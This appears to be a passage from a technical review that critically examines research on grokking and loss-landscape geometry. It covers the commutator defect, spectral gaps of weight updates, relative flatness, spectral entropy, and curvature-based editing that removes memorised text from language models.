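Its connection with generalisation is much less clear. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026) reports on networks trained on two or three operations at once. In the networks trained on three, the first direction explained 70% to 80% of the variance without weight decay, where grokking never happened, and only 50% to 55% with it. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) reports the reverse on two other tasks, SCAN and Dyck, where the first direction explained 15% to 30% without weight decay and 70% to 90% with it. In SCAN, a network translates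 commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In Dyck, it predicts how deeply nested each position is in a string of brackets.

The timing also varies by task. On Dyck, the share of the first direction began to fall before grokking, while on SCAN it kept rising during and after the jump. Xu's papers report conflicting results for modular arithmetic. The single-task paper reports that concentration increases as grokking progresses, whereas the SCAN and Dyck paper lists modular arithmetic among the tasks where it falls before grokking.

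In the multi-task study, Xu also rebuilt trained networks from only their leading directions of change. Between three and ten directions were enough for over 90% test accuracy on every task. In one three-task run, the first direction alone gave test accuracies of 20%, 37% and 48%, where guessing would give about 1%, and the first three gave 74% to 95%. Xu infers that the dominant directions hold the memorised solution and that generalisation depends entirely on the small remaining share of the variance, but these accuracies do not support so sharp a division.

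### The commutator defect

Xu's main signal is the commutator defect, which measures how much the result of two gradient steps depends on their order. Choose two batches of training examples, A and B. Take a step on A and then a step on B, and record where the weights end up. Then return to the start and take the steps in the opposite order. If the gradients are the same everywhere, both routes end at the same point. If the landscape is curved, the first step changes the gradient for the second, and the routes can end apart. The defect is the distance between the two endpoints, divided by the lengths of the two initial steps:

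D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖),

where η is the step size and g_A and g_B are the gradients at the start. For small steps this is approximately

D ≈ ‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖ / (‖g_A‖ · ‖g_B‖),

where H_A and H_B are the Hessians of the loss on each batch. Each measurement takes only four gradient calculations, and nobody has to compute a Hessian.

Xu treats D as a proxy for curvature, but it behaves more like curvature divided by the size of the gradient. For example, a network with one weight, currently at θ = 0, might have loss ½h(θ − a)² on batch A and ½h(θ + a)² on batch B, so that both losses have curvature h. The gradients are −ha and ha, and stepping on A then B ends 2η²h²a away from stepping on B then A. The defect D is therefore 2/a, which doesn't depend on h. If a falls from 1 to 0.1, bringing both minima closer to the current weight, the defect rises from 2 to 20 with no change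 in curvature.

A real network's Hessian differs between batches, so the cancellation will rarely be complete. Still, gradients tend to shrink as a network fits its training data, which could raise the defect by itself. On SCAN and Dyck, Xu adjusted for gradients too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Plotting gradient size beside the defect would help show how much of the defect's growth comes from curvature.

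In the single-task experiments, Xu found that the defect rose to between 500 and 2,000 times its early level in networks that grokked, and to between 30 and 50 times on the two operations that never grokked. Xu dates the onset of the rise to the first step at which the defect exceeds both ten times its early level and an absolute value of 20. In all 12 grokking runs at the standard learning rate, onset came 600 to 1,600 steps before the network reached 90% test accuracy, with an average lead of 1,117 steps.

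Xu also reports that the difference between the two endpoints lies almost entirely off the path that training follows, and infers that curvature builds up to the sides of the path. Most of this separation is a consequence of high dimension. Xu describes the path with 24 directions out of 290,000, and a random vector would have less than 1% of its length in those 24. The measured vectors had 1.8 to 2.9 times as much of their length there as in a random set of directions, so if anything they leaned slightly towards the path.

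### How much warning the defect gives

The lead is longer when training is slower. At the lowest learning rate, onset came within the first 5% of the wait, which Xu describes as a 95% advance warning window. Across learning rates, the lead was roughly proportional to the grokking time raised to the power 1.27. The exponent was 1.18 on SCAN and 1.13 on Dyck.

These fits are weaker evidence than they appear, because the lead is the grokking time minus the onset time. If the onset comes very early, the lead nearly equals the grokking time, and a plot of one against the other will be close to a line even if the onset is unrelated to grokking. The onset time is also little help here in forecasting the jump. Two SCAN runs at the same learning rate both had their onset at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

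The size of the lead also depends on the definition of grokking. Xu defines it in two ways for the same runs, as the first time test accuracy reaches 95% and as the start of three consecutive evaluations above 98%.

| Task and seed | Defect onset | First reaches 95% | Sustains 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, 42 | 200 | 600 | 2,900 |
| Dyck, 137 | 200 | 1,400 | 4,400 |
| Dyck, 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | 7,500 |
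| SCAN, 42 | 700 | 3,000 | 6,500 |
| SCAN, 137 | 1,700 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| SCAN, 2024 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 7,200 |

The defect on Dyck leads grokking by an average of 4,700 steps under the stricter definition and 800 under the looser one. Most of the apparent warning therefore comes after the network has reached 95% accuracy on unseen examples. The same problem affects the first direction of the path on Dyck. In the run with seed 42, its share of the variance peaked at step 600, which is 2,300 steps before grokking by the stricter definition and exactly at grokking by the looser one.

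The statistical significance Xu reports is not good evidence for the forecast. In networks trained on three tasks, onset came before grokking in all 27 cases, and Xu puts the probability of this by chance at 2⁻²⁷. But the 27 cases are not independent, because they come from only nine networks, and the three tasks in each network shared a single defect curve. The test also assumes that onset was equally likely to come before or after grokking, which is implausible for a signal that starts to change early in the very long delay before grokking.

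Xu calls the onset necessary for grokking, but one SCAN network grokked with no detectable onset. The learning-rate experiments in modular arithmetic included 72 runs on the four operations that grok, and Xu's fit uses only 43 of them because it requires a detectable onset. At the fastest rates, memorisation and generalisation overlap and the defect gives no warning.

Xu acknowledges in the single-task paper that the geometric signals, even in combination, do not distinguish grokking tasks from non-grokking tasks in advance. The defect curves of the two groups overlap early on and can be told apart only in retrospect. When Xu removes weight decay, the four operations that normally grok also show comparable growth in the defect but do not generalise. Xu concludes that the defect indicates that the landscape is reorganising, but not whether this will lead to generalisation.

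Xu's experiments do not track the circular mechanism that Nanda and colleagues saw forming before test accuracy jumped, so the defect may rise as that mechanism forms, or it may reflect something unrelated. Measuring both in the same run would test this better than comparing the defect with test accuracy.

### Suppressing and amplifying motion off the path

In the single-task experiments, Xu also took 16 directions from the path of an earlier run and, from step 500 of a new run, removed part or all of the gradient outside them. Removing 75% delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps. Removing all of it prevented grokking in all 12 runs. When Xu used 16 random directions instead, partial removal changed the timing by fewer than 50 steps, though complete removal again prevented grokking.

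The comparison with random directions is a weak control. Sixteen random directions contain almost none of the gradient, so removing 75% of everything outside them amounts to shrinking the whole gradient by 75%. Xu's optimiser, AdamW, divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, which largely cancels a uniform shrinkage, so the comparison was close to no intervention. Keeping the path directions at full strength did change the direction of each update. The experiment therefore shows that some such changes slow grokking, but not that curvature is responsible, because Xu restricted the network's movement without changing the curvature of the loss function.

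Amplifying movement along the commutator direction did not change when networks grokked modular addition. Every 50 steps, Xu pushed the weights in that direction by 50 to 500 times the length of a gradient step. All 27 runs, including those with pushes in random directions, grokked at about the usual 3,200 steps.

The SCAN and Dyck paper reports different results on the other tasks. Xu tried a single large push along the commutator direction, repeated small pushes at right angles to the gradient, and two ways of suppressing motion off the path.

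| Intervention | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large push | No effect | No grokking | About 50% faster |
| Repeated noise | No effect | 32% faster, by Xu's count | About 40% faster |
| Removing off-path gradient | Delayed or prevented | Delayed | Delayed |
| Penalty on off-path gradient | See below | No grokking | Delayed |

According to Xu's summary, the penalty prevented grokking in modular arithmetic, but the single-task paper describes no such experiment. The 32% speed-up that Xu reports on SCAN is also doubtful. The run with noise grokked at about step 8,500, while the three ordinary runs took between 9,500 and 17,500 steps. Xu says the speed-up is relative to the fastest ordinary run, but that gain is 11%. In the paper's main set of SCAN runs, three networks trained at the same learning rate with no intervention grokked even sooner, between steps 6,500 and 7,200.

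The Dyck result is stronger, since a single push along the commutator direction roughly halved the delay, from 2,900 steps to 1,500. But Xu lists no matching push in a random direction for Dyck, so the choice of direction may not have mattered.

Xu's multi-task deletion experiments used one seed and one level of weight decay. In a two-task network, removing 1% of the off-path gradient delayed grokking by 29%, and removing 7% tripled the wait to about 42,600 steps. With 10%, 15% or 25% removed, the network did not grok within the 50,000-step budget, but with 50% removed it grokked at about step 36,900. Xu suggests that large deletions open up an alternative route to generalisation. Ordinary variation between runs is a simpler possible explanation, because the 7% run took most of the budget and the runs that failed may only have needed longer. The paper also reports that removing 25% with the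 same seed delayed grokking only to step 23,700, which conflicts with the failure at 25%.

Together, the suppression results make a fair case that small networks need to move in directions outside the main path to grok. They provide much less evidence about curvature. Experiments on relative flatness and on the spectral entropy of representations intervene on geometry more directly.

### Negative curvature before the jump

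The multi-task paper includes Hessian measurements. Xu estimated the lowest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the negative of the Hessian, which turns the vector towards the direction where the loss curves downwards most steeply. The table gives averages over three seeds for networks trained on addition and multiplication together. The last column shows how far the defect precedes grokking, as a share of the time to grokking.

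| Weight decay | Addition reaches 90% (step) | Lowest eigenvalue | Defect lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | −63.4 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | −35.7 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | −17.4 | 70% |
| 0 | Never | −49.5 | None |

Among the networks that grokked, those with stronger weight decay reached more negative curvature and generalised sooner. Several theories of the delay also predict that stronger weight decay shortens it. The network without weight decay, in the last row, never generalised, even though its eigenvalue reached about −50, more negative than at a weight decay of 0.5. Three-task networks with a weight decay of 0.1 grokked with eigenvalues of only −1.5 to −4.3. The depth of the negative curvature is therefore a very poor predictor of whether a network will generalise.

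Xu concludes that negative curvature is necessary for grokking but not sufficient. Xu is right that it is not sufficient, but showing that it is necessary would require an experiment that removed the negative curvature and prevented grokking, or at least a comparison with networks that never had any. Negative eigenvalues are common in neural networks, so finding them in every grokking run is unsurprising.

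The order of events matters more for the claim about curvature collapse, because the collapse follows a period of growth. In Xu's networks, negative curvature deepens during the memorisation plateau and eases as the network generalises. By the time the first task groks, the lowest eigenvalue has moved back towards zero. The defect can follow a similar course: at a weight decay of 0.1, it spiked repeatedly during the delay and was close to zero at the end of training. Someone who watched only for a collapse would miss the growth that precedes generalisation and might give a warning.

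This easing should also not be treated as the same event that Aljaafari and colleagues observed. If the lowest eigenvalue rises from −63 to zero and nothing else changes, the Hessian trace rises by 63, so total curvature by that measure increases. A score built from the largest positive eigenvalues would not change. Xu's measurements concern the downward-curving end of the spectrum and the TRACE results probably concern the sharpest upward-curving directions, so their agreement on a "rise and fall of curvature" is mostly a matter of wording.

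### A signal that depends on the averaging window

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, proposes a broader theory in which gaps in the spectrum of recent weight updates govern sudden changes in training. Xu takes the last W updates, computes the inner product of every pair, and finds the eigenvalues of the resulting W × W matrix. When only a few eigenvalues are large, the updates lie mostly along a few shared directions. For grokking, Xu tracks the gap between the second and third eigenvalues.

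This gap shrank before grokking in all 24 runs with weight decay, and in only one of 24 without it. That one network also grokked eventually, at step 41,700, which supports the theory. But the comparison confounds grokking with weight decay, since only one group had weight decay. On Dyck and SCAN, the gap also shrank in runs without weight decay, only more gradually, so the count depends partly on how a decline is defined.

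The multi-task paper has a better comparison because it includes the two operations that do not grok even with weight decay. Xu found no decline in the gap in those runs. A related ratio, which measures how far the leading update directions stand out from the rest, was about 3.4 early in those runs and about 1.4 in the runs that went on to grok. This may be the most promising result in the series, because the ratio could separate the two kinds of task before the jump. The result rests on two non-grokking operations, and the next step would be to fix a threshold and use it to predict which new tasks will grok.

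In modular arithmetic, one direction in the attention weights comes to dominate before grokking, but on Dyck and SCAN this happens after it. Xu holds that the theory predicts both patterns. If so, the order of these events cannot count as evidence for the theory, which makes this part of it less convincing.

A more basic problem is that the result depends on the choice of W. Xu compared the gap with validation loss (the loss on held-out text) in a 51-million-weight language model trained on simple children's stories. In the same training run, the loss moved one measurement before the gap with a window of 10 updates and one measurement after it with a window of 20, so the order came from the analysis. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (2026) gives the correlation as −0.74 with a window of 10, −0.09 with 15, −0.55 with 20 and −0.15 with 25. The figure for a window of 10 matches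 one of four seeds, and the correlation was weaker in the other three, with magnitudes of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19.

Xu says the theory predicts this reversal because a longer window averages over more steps. But an average that reaches further into the past would normally respond later. The reversal may instead come from how the windows are dated. Xu defines the window in one place as starting at its date and in another as ending at its date. A window that starts at its date contains later updates, so it would appear to lead for that reason alone, and a longer one would appear to lead by more.

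This reversal occurred in ordinary language-model training, and grokking may behave differently. But Xu's grokking analyses used windows of 3, 5 and 10 updates for different tasks, and *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) uses 20. Claims about which signal changes first in these spectra are unreliable until someone repeats each analysis with several window lengths and a consistent rule for assigning each window to a training step.

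### Gradient avalanches and a task with no unseen examples

In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Ping Wang (2026) borrows a model of earthquakes. Wang assigns each weight to a node of a random network and marks the 10% of weights with the largest gradients as active. Each active node passes 30% of its gradient to its neighbours, which may push some of them over the activity threshold, and the process repeats for up to 20 rounds. The size of the resulting "avalanche" is the total number of times a node becomes active.

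Wang then applies finite-size scaling, which compares systems of different sizes. If the largest avalanche in a network with N weights grows in proportion to N^D, Wang calls D the effective dimension. Across eight networks with 81 to 2,001 weights, D rose from 0.90 before the transition to 1.20 after it. Ten times as many weights would thus make the largest avalanche about 8 times as large before the transition and 16 times as large after it.

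The task was XOR, in which a network classifies two binary digits as the same or different. Wang trained and tested on all four possible inputs. Wang acknowledges this and considers it an advantage, since it isolates the change in the gradients from differences between training and test performance. But a network that has seen every possible input cannot show a shift from memorisation to generalisation, because a lookup table with four entries would also get a perfect score. In Wang's main example, training and evaluation accuracy jump together at epoch 27, so the delay that defines grokking is also missing.

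In the avalanche measure, a tenth of the weights are active at the start by definition, so avalanche size grows with N almost automatically. Wang finds that even random gradients give a D of 0.99. The result therefore depends entirely on modest departures from 1. Wang attributes these to correlations between the gradients of different weights, but the connections in the random network do not reflect how the weights interact. Shuffling the real gradients among the nodes would test this explanation. If D still changed, the cause would be the distribution of gradient sizes, not their correlations. A changing exponent also does not show that the transition sharpens as the system grows, which is what Bi and colleagues tested.

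In a companion study with a proper test set, *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, Wang (2026) trained transformers on 80% of the table for addition modulo 59. The avalanches were computed separately from training, whereas in the XOR study they had altered the weight updates. D fell from 1.12 to 0.92, whereas it rose in the XOR study, although the XOR paper says the companion study confirmed an "identical" signature. Wang suggests that both tasks are drawn towards a shared critical state at D = 1. That is hard to reconcile with the XOR networks, which started 0.10 below that value and ended further away, 0.20 above it.

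Wang also reports that D stayed above 1 in networks that never grokked, and that their curve separated from that of the grokking networks 100 to 200 epochs before the jump. However, the grokking group contained six chosen widths, while the other group contained every available width that had failed to grok. Because D is a slope fitted across network sizes, a different mix of sizes could change it. The crossing of D = 1 appears only when Wang aligns the runs by the epoch at which each one grokked, not in ordinary training time, and this alignment is impossible before the jump.

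## Interventions on curvature and representation

Grokking experiments can show that a geometric change precedes or accompanies generalisation. To test whether the change contributes, researchers have to alter the geometry and measure the effect on generalisation. Xu's interventions restricted or pushed a network's movement but did not alter the curvature of its loss function. Other groups have intervened more directly, some during training and one on finished models. They measured accuracy on unseen examples or the reproduction of training text, so their results are more relevant to generalisation and memorisation than to abstraction.

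### The rescaling problem

A basic weakness of flatness as an explanation of generalisation is that one can change it without changing what the network does. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed this for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so if every weight in one layer grows tenfold and every weight in the next shrinks tenfold, the network's outputs stay the same.

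A network with two weights shows that the Hessian can change while the function stays the same. Suppose the network computes f(x) = v·max(ux, 0), with u positive, and is trained on the single example x = 1 with target 1. The loss is ½(uv − 1)². Every pair of weights with uv = 1 fits the example perfectly and computes the same function, max(x, 0). At any such pair, the Hessian has v² and u² on its diagonal and 1 in the other two positions, so its eigenvalues are 0 and u² + v². The sharpness, which is the larger eigenvalue, is 2 when u = v = 1 and 100.01 when u = 10 and v = 0.1.

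Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum of such a network with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent minimum that is arbitrarily sharp. The problem also affects transformers, whatever activation function they use. An attention head compares positions by multiplying queries by keys, so scaling the query weights up and the key weights down by the same factor changes the Hessian but not the output.

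Flatness may still matter in ordinary training, because gradient descent may never reach such lopsided solutions. But a fall in sharpness or in the Hessian trace during a run, like the one in the TRACE experiments, could partly reflect a change in the relative scale of the layers. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) still treats the rescaling problem as a critical limitation of the idea that flat minima generalise.

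### Relative flatness

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, proposed a measure that takes the size of the weights into account. Choose one layer, and let w_s be the list of weights leading into neuron s of the next layer. Then

κ = Σ (w_s · w_s′) Tr(H_s,s′),

where the sum runs over all pairs of neurons s and s′, and H_s,s′ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights in w_s and w_s′. Despite the name "relative flatness", a low κ means a flat solution and a high κ a sharp one.

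In the two-weight network, κ for the output layer is v² × u², which equals 1 at every solution. Moving to a solution where v is ten times smaller divides v² by 100 and multiplies the curvature, u², by 100, so κ stays the same.

Rescaling individual neurons in the layer that supplies the features can still change the measure, and this exception matters for later experiments. Suppose two of these neurons both output 1 and both have an outgoing weight of 1. With the same squared loss, κ is (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 4. If the first neuron's output becomes ten times larger and its outgoing weight ten times smaller, the network's output is unchanged, but κ becomes (0.01 + 1) × (100 + 1), or about 102. Petzka and colleagues remove this problem by first rescaling each feature neuron according to its variance over the data.

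Their argument for a link with generalisation starts from the identity w(φ + Aφ) = (w + wA)φ, where φ is the list of features, w the weights that act on them, and A any matrix. Changing the features by Aφ therefore has the same effect as changing the weights by wA, so if the loss is flat over those weights, small changes in the features barely affect it. If such changes do not alter the right answer, and the training examples represent the wider data well, a low κ should mean a small gap between the training loss and the loss on new data.

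Both conditions are essential. On artificial data, Petzka and colleagues found that the correlation between κ and the gap disappeared when nearby points often had different labels. Across 110 solutions for a small image classifier, where the conditions are more plausible, κ correlated with the gap more strongly than the Hessian trace and three other measures did.

### Flatness and clustering during grokking

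Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, used grokking to compare relative flatness with neural collapse. In neural collapse, the representations of all the examples in a class gather at one point just before the output layer, and the points for different classes spread out as evenly as possible. Some researchers have suspected that generalisation depends on neural collapse. Han and colleagues scored clustering by dividing the spread within classes by the squared distance between class means and summing over all pairs of classes, so a low score means tight, well-separated clusters.

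They trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic for a million steps, using half of the table as training data and a weight decay of 1.0, and averaged the results over three seeds. κ stayed high while the network memorised and fell sharply only near the onset of generalisation. The clustering score began to fall during memorisation, then dropped sharply as generalisation began.

This timing is consistent with flatness being either a cause or an effect of generalisation, and Han and colleagues agree that it cannot resolve the question. Their estimate of how well the training examples represent the data also improved when validation accuracy first rose. So even if Petzka and colleagues' theory is right, flatness was not the only relevant quantity that changed at that point.

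Han and colleagues tested whether generalisation needs clustering by rewarding loose clusters during training. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and subtracted a small multiple of the clustering score from the loss. The clusters loosened and the class means became less evenly spaced, but validation accuracy was unaffected and κ stayed low.

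These runs provide a counterexample to the claim that generalisation requires tight clusters, but a somewhat fragile one. A reward ten times stronger made training unstable. In a better set-up, with randomly cropped and flipped images and a modified network that reached 94% accuracy instead of 78%, the original reward no longer loosened the clusters.

Han and colleagues also explain why clustering and flatness so often occur together. They proved that, under full neural collapse, κ is at most about

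s²k³M⁴ exp(−sM²k/(k − 1))

when s is large. Here k is the number of classes, M is the distance of each class mean from the overall mean, and s is the scale of the output weights. As training continues, s can grow without any change in the clusters. The outputs become more confident, and the exponential eventually outweighs the growth of s². Collapse alone does not guarantee a flat solution, since κ can still be high when s is small.

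### A reward for sharpness

For their main experiment, Han and colleagues subtracted a multiple of κ from the loss, so that training rewarded sharp solutions. They tried this on CIFAR-10, on a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, and on SST-5, where two small pretrained language models sorted text into five classes. Training accuracy approached 100% in all four cases, but validation accuracy suffered:

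| Network and task | Ordinary training | With sharpness reward |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 60% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-100 | 43% | 38% |
| TinyBERT, SST-5 | 44% | 38% |
| DistilGPT2, SST-5 | 45% | 37% |

When Han and colleagues removed the reward partway through training, validation accuracy rose to about its ordinary level. On CIFAR-10, κ fell from 2,210 just before the removal to 1.9 at the end of training. The networks had fitted their training data long before they reached their best validation accuracy, a delay that Han and colleagues compare to grokking. They conclude that relative flatness is necessary for generalisation, although elsewhere they call it "potentially necessary".

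The experiment is a real advance on correlations, because the reward clearly lowered accuracy in several kinds of network. Whether it did so through sharpness is harder to say. For a single example, the reward uses the formula

κ = ‖W‖² × (1 − Σp_c²) × ‖φ‖²,

where W is the matrix of output weights, φ is the list of features and p_c is the probability that the network gives to class c. Strictly, this is an upper bound on relative flatness. The middle factor is close to zero when the network is confident and largest when it gives every class the same probability. The reward therefore favours large weights and unconfident predictions, while the ordinary loss favours confident ones.

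To keep training stable, Han and colleagues fixed the length of φ at 1 and, on CIFAR-10, capped that of W at 50. With ten classes, the middle factor cannot exceed 0.9, so κ cannot exceed 50² × 0.9 = 2,250. The measured value of 2,210 is 98% of that maximum. On ImageNet-100, where the cap was 150, the maximum is 22,275 and the measured value was 22,213. Training had evidently pushed the weights to the cap and made the predictions almost uniform, at least in the softened form that the reward uses. This extreme state might impair learning for reasons unrelated to the shape of the loss.

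The formula also shows that high accuracy does not require a low κ. For ten perfectly collapsed classes with M = 1 and an overall mean of zero, κ is about 38 when s = 3 and about 0.27 when s = 10. The two networks classify every input identically, because multiplying all the output scores by the same positive number does not change which is highest. Petzka and colleagues' theory concerns the loss, which depends on confidence, so this example does not refute it. But the theory does not directly explain the drop in accuracy from 78% to 60%.

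Some of Han and colleagues' own networks were sharp and still generalised well. They varied the strength of the reward and the cap on the weights, using one seed:

| Reward strength | Weight cap | κ | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50 | High | Slightly below 78% |
| 0.01 | 20 | High, but lower than with a cap of 50 | About 75% |
| 0.01 | 50 | About 2,000 | About 60% |
| 0.01 | 100 | Nearly four times as high | About 50% |

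Accuracy falls as the cap rises, which suggests a graded effect. But Han and colleagues acknowledge that an intermediate reward can produce a sharp solution "without significantly degrading performance". They concluded that neural collapse is not necessary for generalisation because a network could generalise without it. By the same standard, the run with a reward strength of 0.001 is evidence that flatness is not necessary either, unless "necessary" means only that the best accuracy requires a flat solution.

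The cause of the recovery is also unclear, because Han and colleagues did more than remove the reward. On CIFAR-10, they raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1, let it decay gradually, introduced weight decay and stopped fixing the length of the features. They say these changes helped the network leave the sharp solution. A run with the same changes but the reward still in place would show how much of the recovery came from removing it.

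Another difficulty is that κ covers only one layer. Adilova, Abourayya and colleagues (2023) note in *FAM* that, according to the theory, flatness in any one layer is enough for good generalisation. A sharp final layer should then be harmless if some other layer is flat. Han and colleagues reply that a single-layer measure is practical for networks of any size and allows a fair comparison with neural collapse, which also concerns one layer. They add that κ appears to behave similarly across layers. If so, measuring κ in the other layers of the penalised networks would strengthen their case.

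If flatness drives generalisation, encouraging it should help. Adilova and colleagues added κ to the loss as a penalty and found mostly small gains. Accuracy rose from 95.53% to 95.62% on CIFAR-10, from 97.72% to 97.81% on photographs of house numbers and from 94.57% to 94.6% on pictures of clothing. It rose more on CIFAR-100, from 84.48% to 87.2%, and a language model improved from 67.4% to 69.8% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

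The most striking gain, on repairing images of damaged skulls, is doubtful. A score for overlap with the true shape rose from 0.646 to 0.718. But networks with too strong a penalty scored just as well by producing nearly the same skull for every patient, so the score can't be used to tell a good repair from a generic one.

Han and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry arises because ordinary training already favours flat solutions, so encouraging them further gains little. This is plausible, and they sensibly conclude that κ may be more useful as a diagnostic than as a training target. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma identify one scenario for two-layer ReLU networks in which flatness provably implies generalisation, but argue that flatness does not fully explain why methods that seek it succeed. In reply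 to earlier criticism of flatness, Han and colleagues argue that much of it concerns measures that rescaling can change, but they leave open how far it applies to κ.

Flatness may well contribute to generalisation, but these experiments do not show that it is necessary. A better test would be to return to modular arithmetic, keep κ high without forcing the outputs to be uncertain, and check whether the network still groks. Han and colleagues report no experiments that reward sharpness on that task, and they say it is unclear whether the delays they induced on other tasks have the same mechanism as ordinary grokking.

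### Spectral entropy and mixed representations

In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) intervened on representations instead of the loss. Their measure, spectral entropy, is the logarithm of the representations' effective rank, divided by its maximum so that it lies between 0 and 1.

In a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 97, entropy fell from about 0.78 to about 0.61 by the time the network generalised, at step 14,360 on average. With 128 dimensions, this is a drop in effective rank from about 44 to 19. A rapid fall in entropy preceded generalisation in all ten runs, by an average of 1,020 steps. On a second task, composing rearrangements of five objects, all ten networks grokked, but the same criterion detected a fall beforehand in only five. Truong and colleagues attribute the misses to the speed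 of grokking on that task, which left little time to detect a fall with a 1,000-step window.

They also claim that entropy always crosses a critical threshold of 0.609 before generalisation. But 0.609 is the average entropy at the moment of grokking, and individual values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so at least one network generalised while its entropy was still above the threshold. They forecast when a network will grok with a quoted average error of 4.1%, but that figure applies one step before the event, when simply predicting "now" would be almost perfect. For individual forecasts, they give a margin of about 6,000 steps either way.

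Before computing the loss, Truong and colleagues replaced each example's representation with a mix of 90% itself and 10% that of another example in the batch. In a further experiment, they also rescaled the weights to match their overall size in ordinary runs, in case weight size, rather than the mixing, caused any delay.

| Condition | Networks that grokked | Average step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10 of 10 | 14,360 |
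| Mixing | 10 of 10 | 19,420 |
| Mixing with matched weight size | 28 of 30 | 22,664 |

The first delay is marginally significant (p = 0.044), but the second is much clearer (p = 0.00005). The matched runs are good evidence that a change in total weight size does not explain the whole delay. They are much weaker evidence that entropy explains it, because mixing does not directly raise entropy. If the two examples are unrelated, the covariance of the mixture is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 times the original covariance. Every eigenvalue shrinks by the same factor, so the spectral entropy stays the same.

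Any effect of mixing on entropy must therefore come through changes in training. Mixing contaminates each example with information about another, usually one with a different answer, which could itself slow learning. If entropy normally falls as the network learns the rule, anything that slows learning will also keep entropy high for longer. A useful control would slow training in another way, such as by corrupting a few labels, and check whether entropy follows the same course. The rescaling also needs a control without mixing, because forcing the weights to follow the size they had in other runs may itself cause delay.

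Truong and colleagues also report that mixing prevented entropy from falling below the threshold, yet all ten of these networks eventually generalised. Either entropy crossed the threshold later and mixing only delayed the fall, or generalisation does not require the fall. The researchers are rightly cautious about the broader claim, saying that mixing may have altered the gradients or the optimiser's internal estimates and describing their evidence as "interventional" instead of fully causal.

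Low entropy is not sufficient for generalisation. Truong and colleagues trained a transformer and a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network without attention, on arithmetic modulo 41. Both memorised the training data within 500 steps, and the transformer grokked by about step 1,600. In the perceptron, entropy collapsed from 0.76 to 0.15, much further than in any of the transformers, but test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps.

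Which directions remained seems to matter more than how many. As entropy fell in five further transformer runs, the main directions of the representations increasingly matched the waves of the circular mechanism for modular addition. The average correlation between entropy and this match was −0.82. In the perceptron, the match stayed near zero. A network can evidently compress its representations into a few directions that are useless for the task, so a fall in dimension alone is not evidence of abstraction.

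### Editing trained models by curvature

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* found that memorised content can also be stored in weight directions where the loss looks flat on average. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, of the interpretability company Goodfire, attribute this to averaging. A small change to the weights that store an exact passage may make the model lose it, so the loss on that passage curves steeply. But different passages depend on different directions, so averaging over them makes the curvature in each direction look small.

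For example, suppose that a model has memorised 1,000 items. Each has a curvature of 100 along its own private direction and none along the other items' private directions. All 1,000 items also use one shared mechanism, which has a curvature of 5 for every item. Averaged over all the items, each private direction has a curvature of 100/1,000 = 0.1, while the shared direction still has 5. A private direction is therefore 20 times as sharp as the shared one for its own item, but one-fiftieth as sharp on average.

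In this example, whether a study finds curvature collapse depends on how it measures curvature. The 1,000 private directions contribute 100 to the Hessian trace, and the shared direction contributes 5. If the model forgot every memorised item but kept the shared mechanism, the trace would fall from 105 to 5 while sharpness stayed at 5. A score based on the ten largest eigenvalues, as the TRACE score may be, would change little.

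Merullo and colleagues tested this account by editing trained models. For each weight matrix, they measured how the layer's inputs vary together and how the gradients at its outputs vary together. They combined the two into an approximation of the average curvature, known as K-FAC, and used it to rank directions from sharp to flat. They kept the sharpest directions, up to a chosen share of the total curvature, and deleted the rest.

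They applied this to three layers of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights, and retained 60% of the curvature in the matrices they edited. They compared it with BalancedSubnet, which learns from labelled examples which weights to remove, and with a simpler edit that removes the weakest directions of a weight matrix without measuring curvature. The table shows how often each model reproduced memorised text exactly. The last column gives perplexity on ordinary text, where lower is better.

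| Edit | Training passages | Famous quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Weakest directions | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

The curvature edit removed most recitation, including recitation of quotations that played no part in choosing the edit. But the simpler edit did almost as well, which weakens the case that curvature explains the effect. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in a smaller model with 1 billion weights, where recitation of quotations fell to 27.7%, against 39.6% with the simpler edit. Merullo and colleagues also used memorised examples to choose which layers to edit, so the method did rely on some labels.

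Merullo and colleagues found stronger evidence in an image classifier. They gave 10% of its training images random labels, which the network could learn only by memorising them. After the edit, the network reproduced 3.5% of these labels, down from 81.6%, and gave the correct label for 66.5% of the same images, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on unseen images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. In this network, the flat directions contained memorised content that interfered with generalisation.

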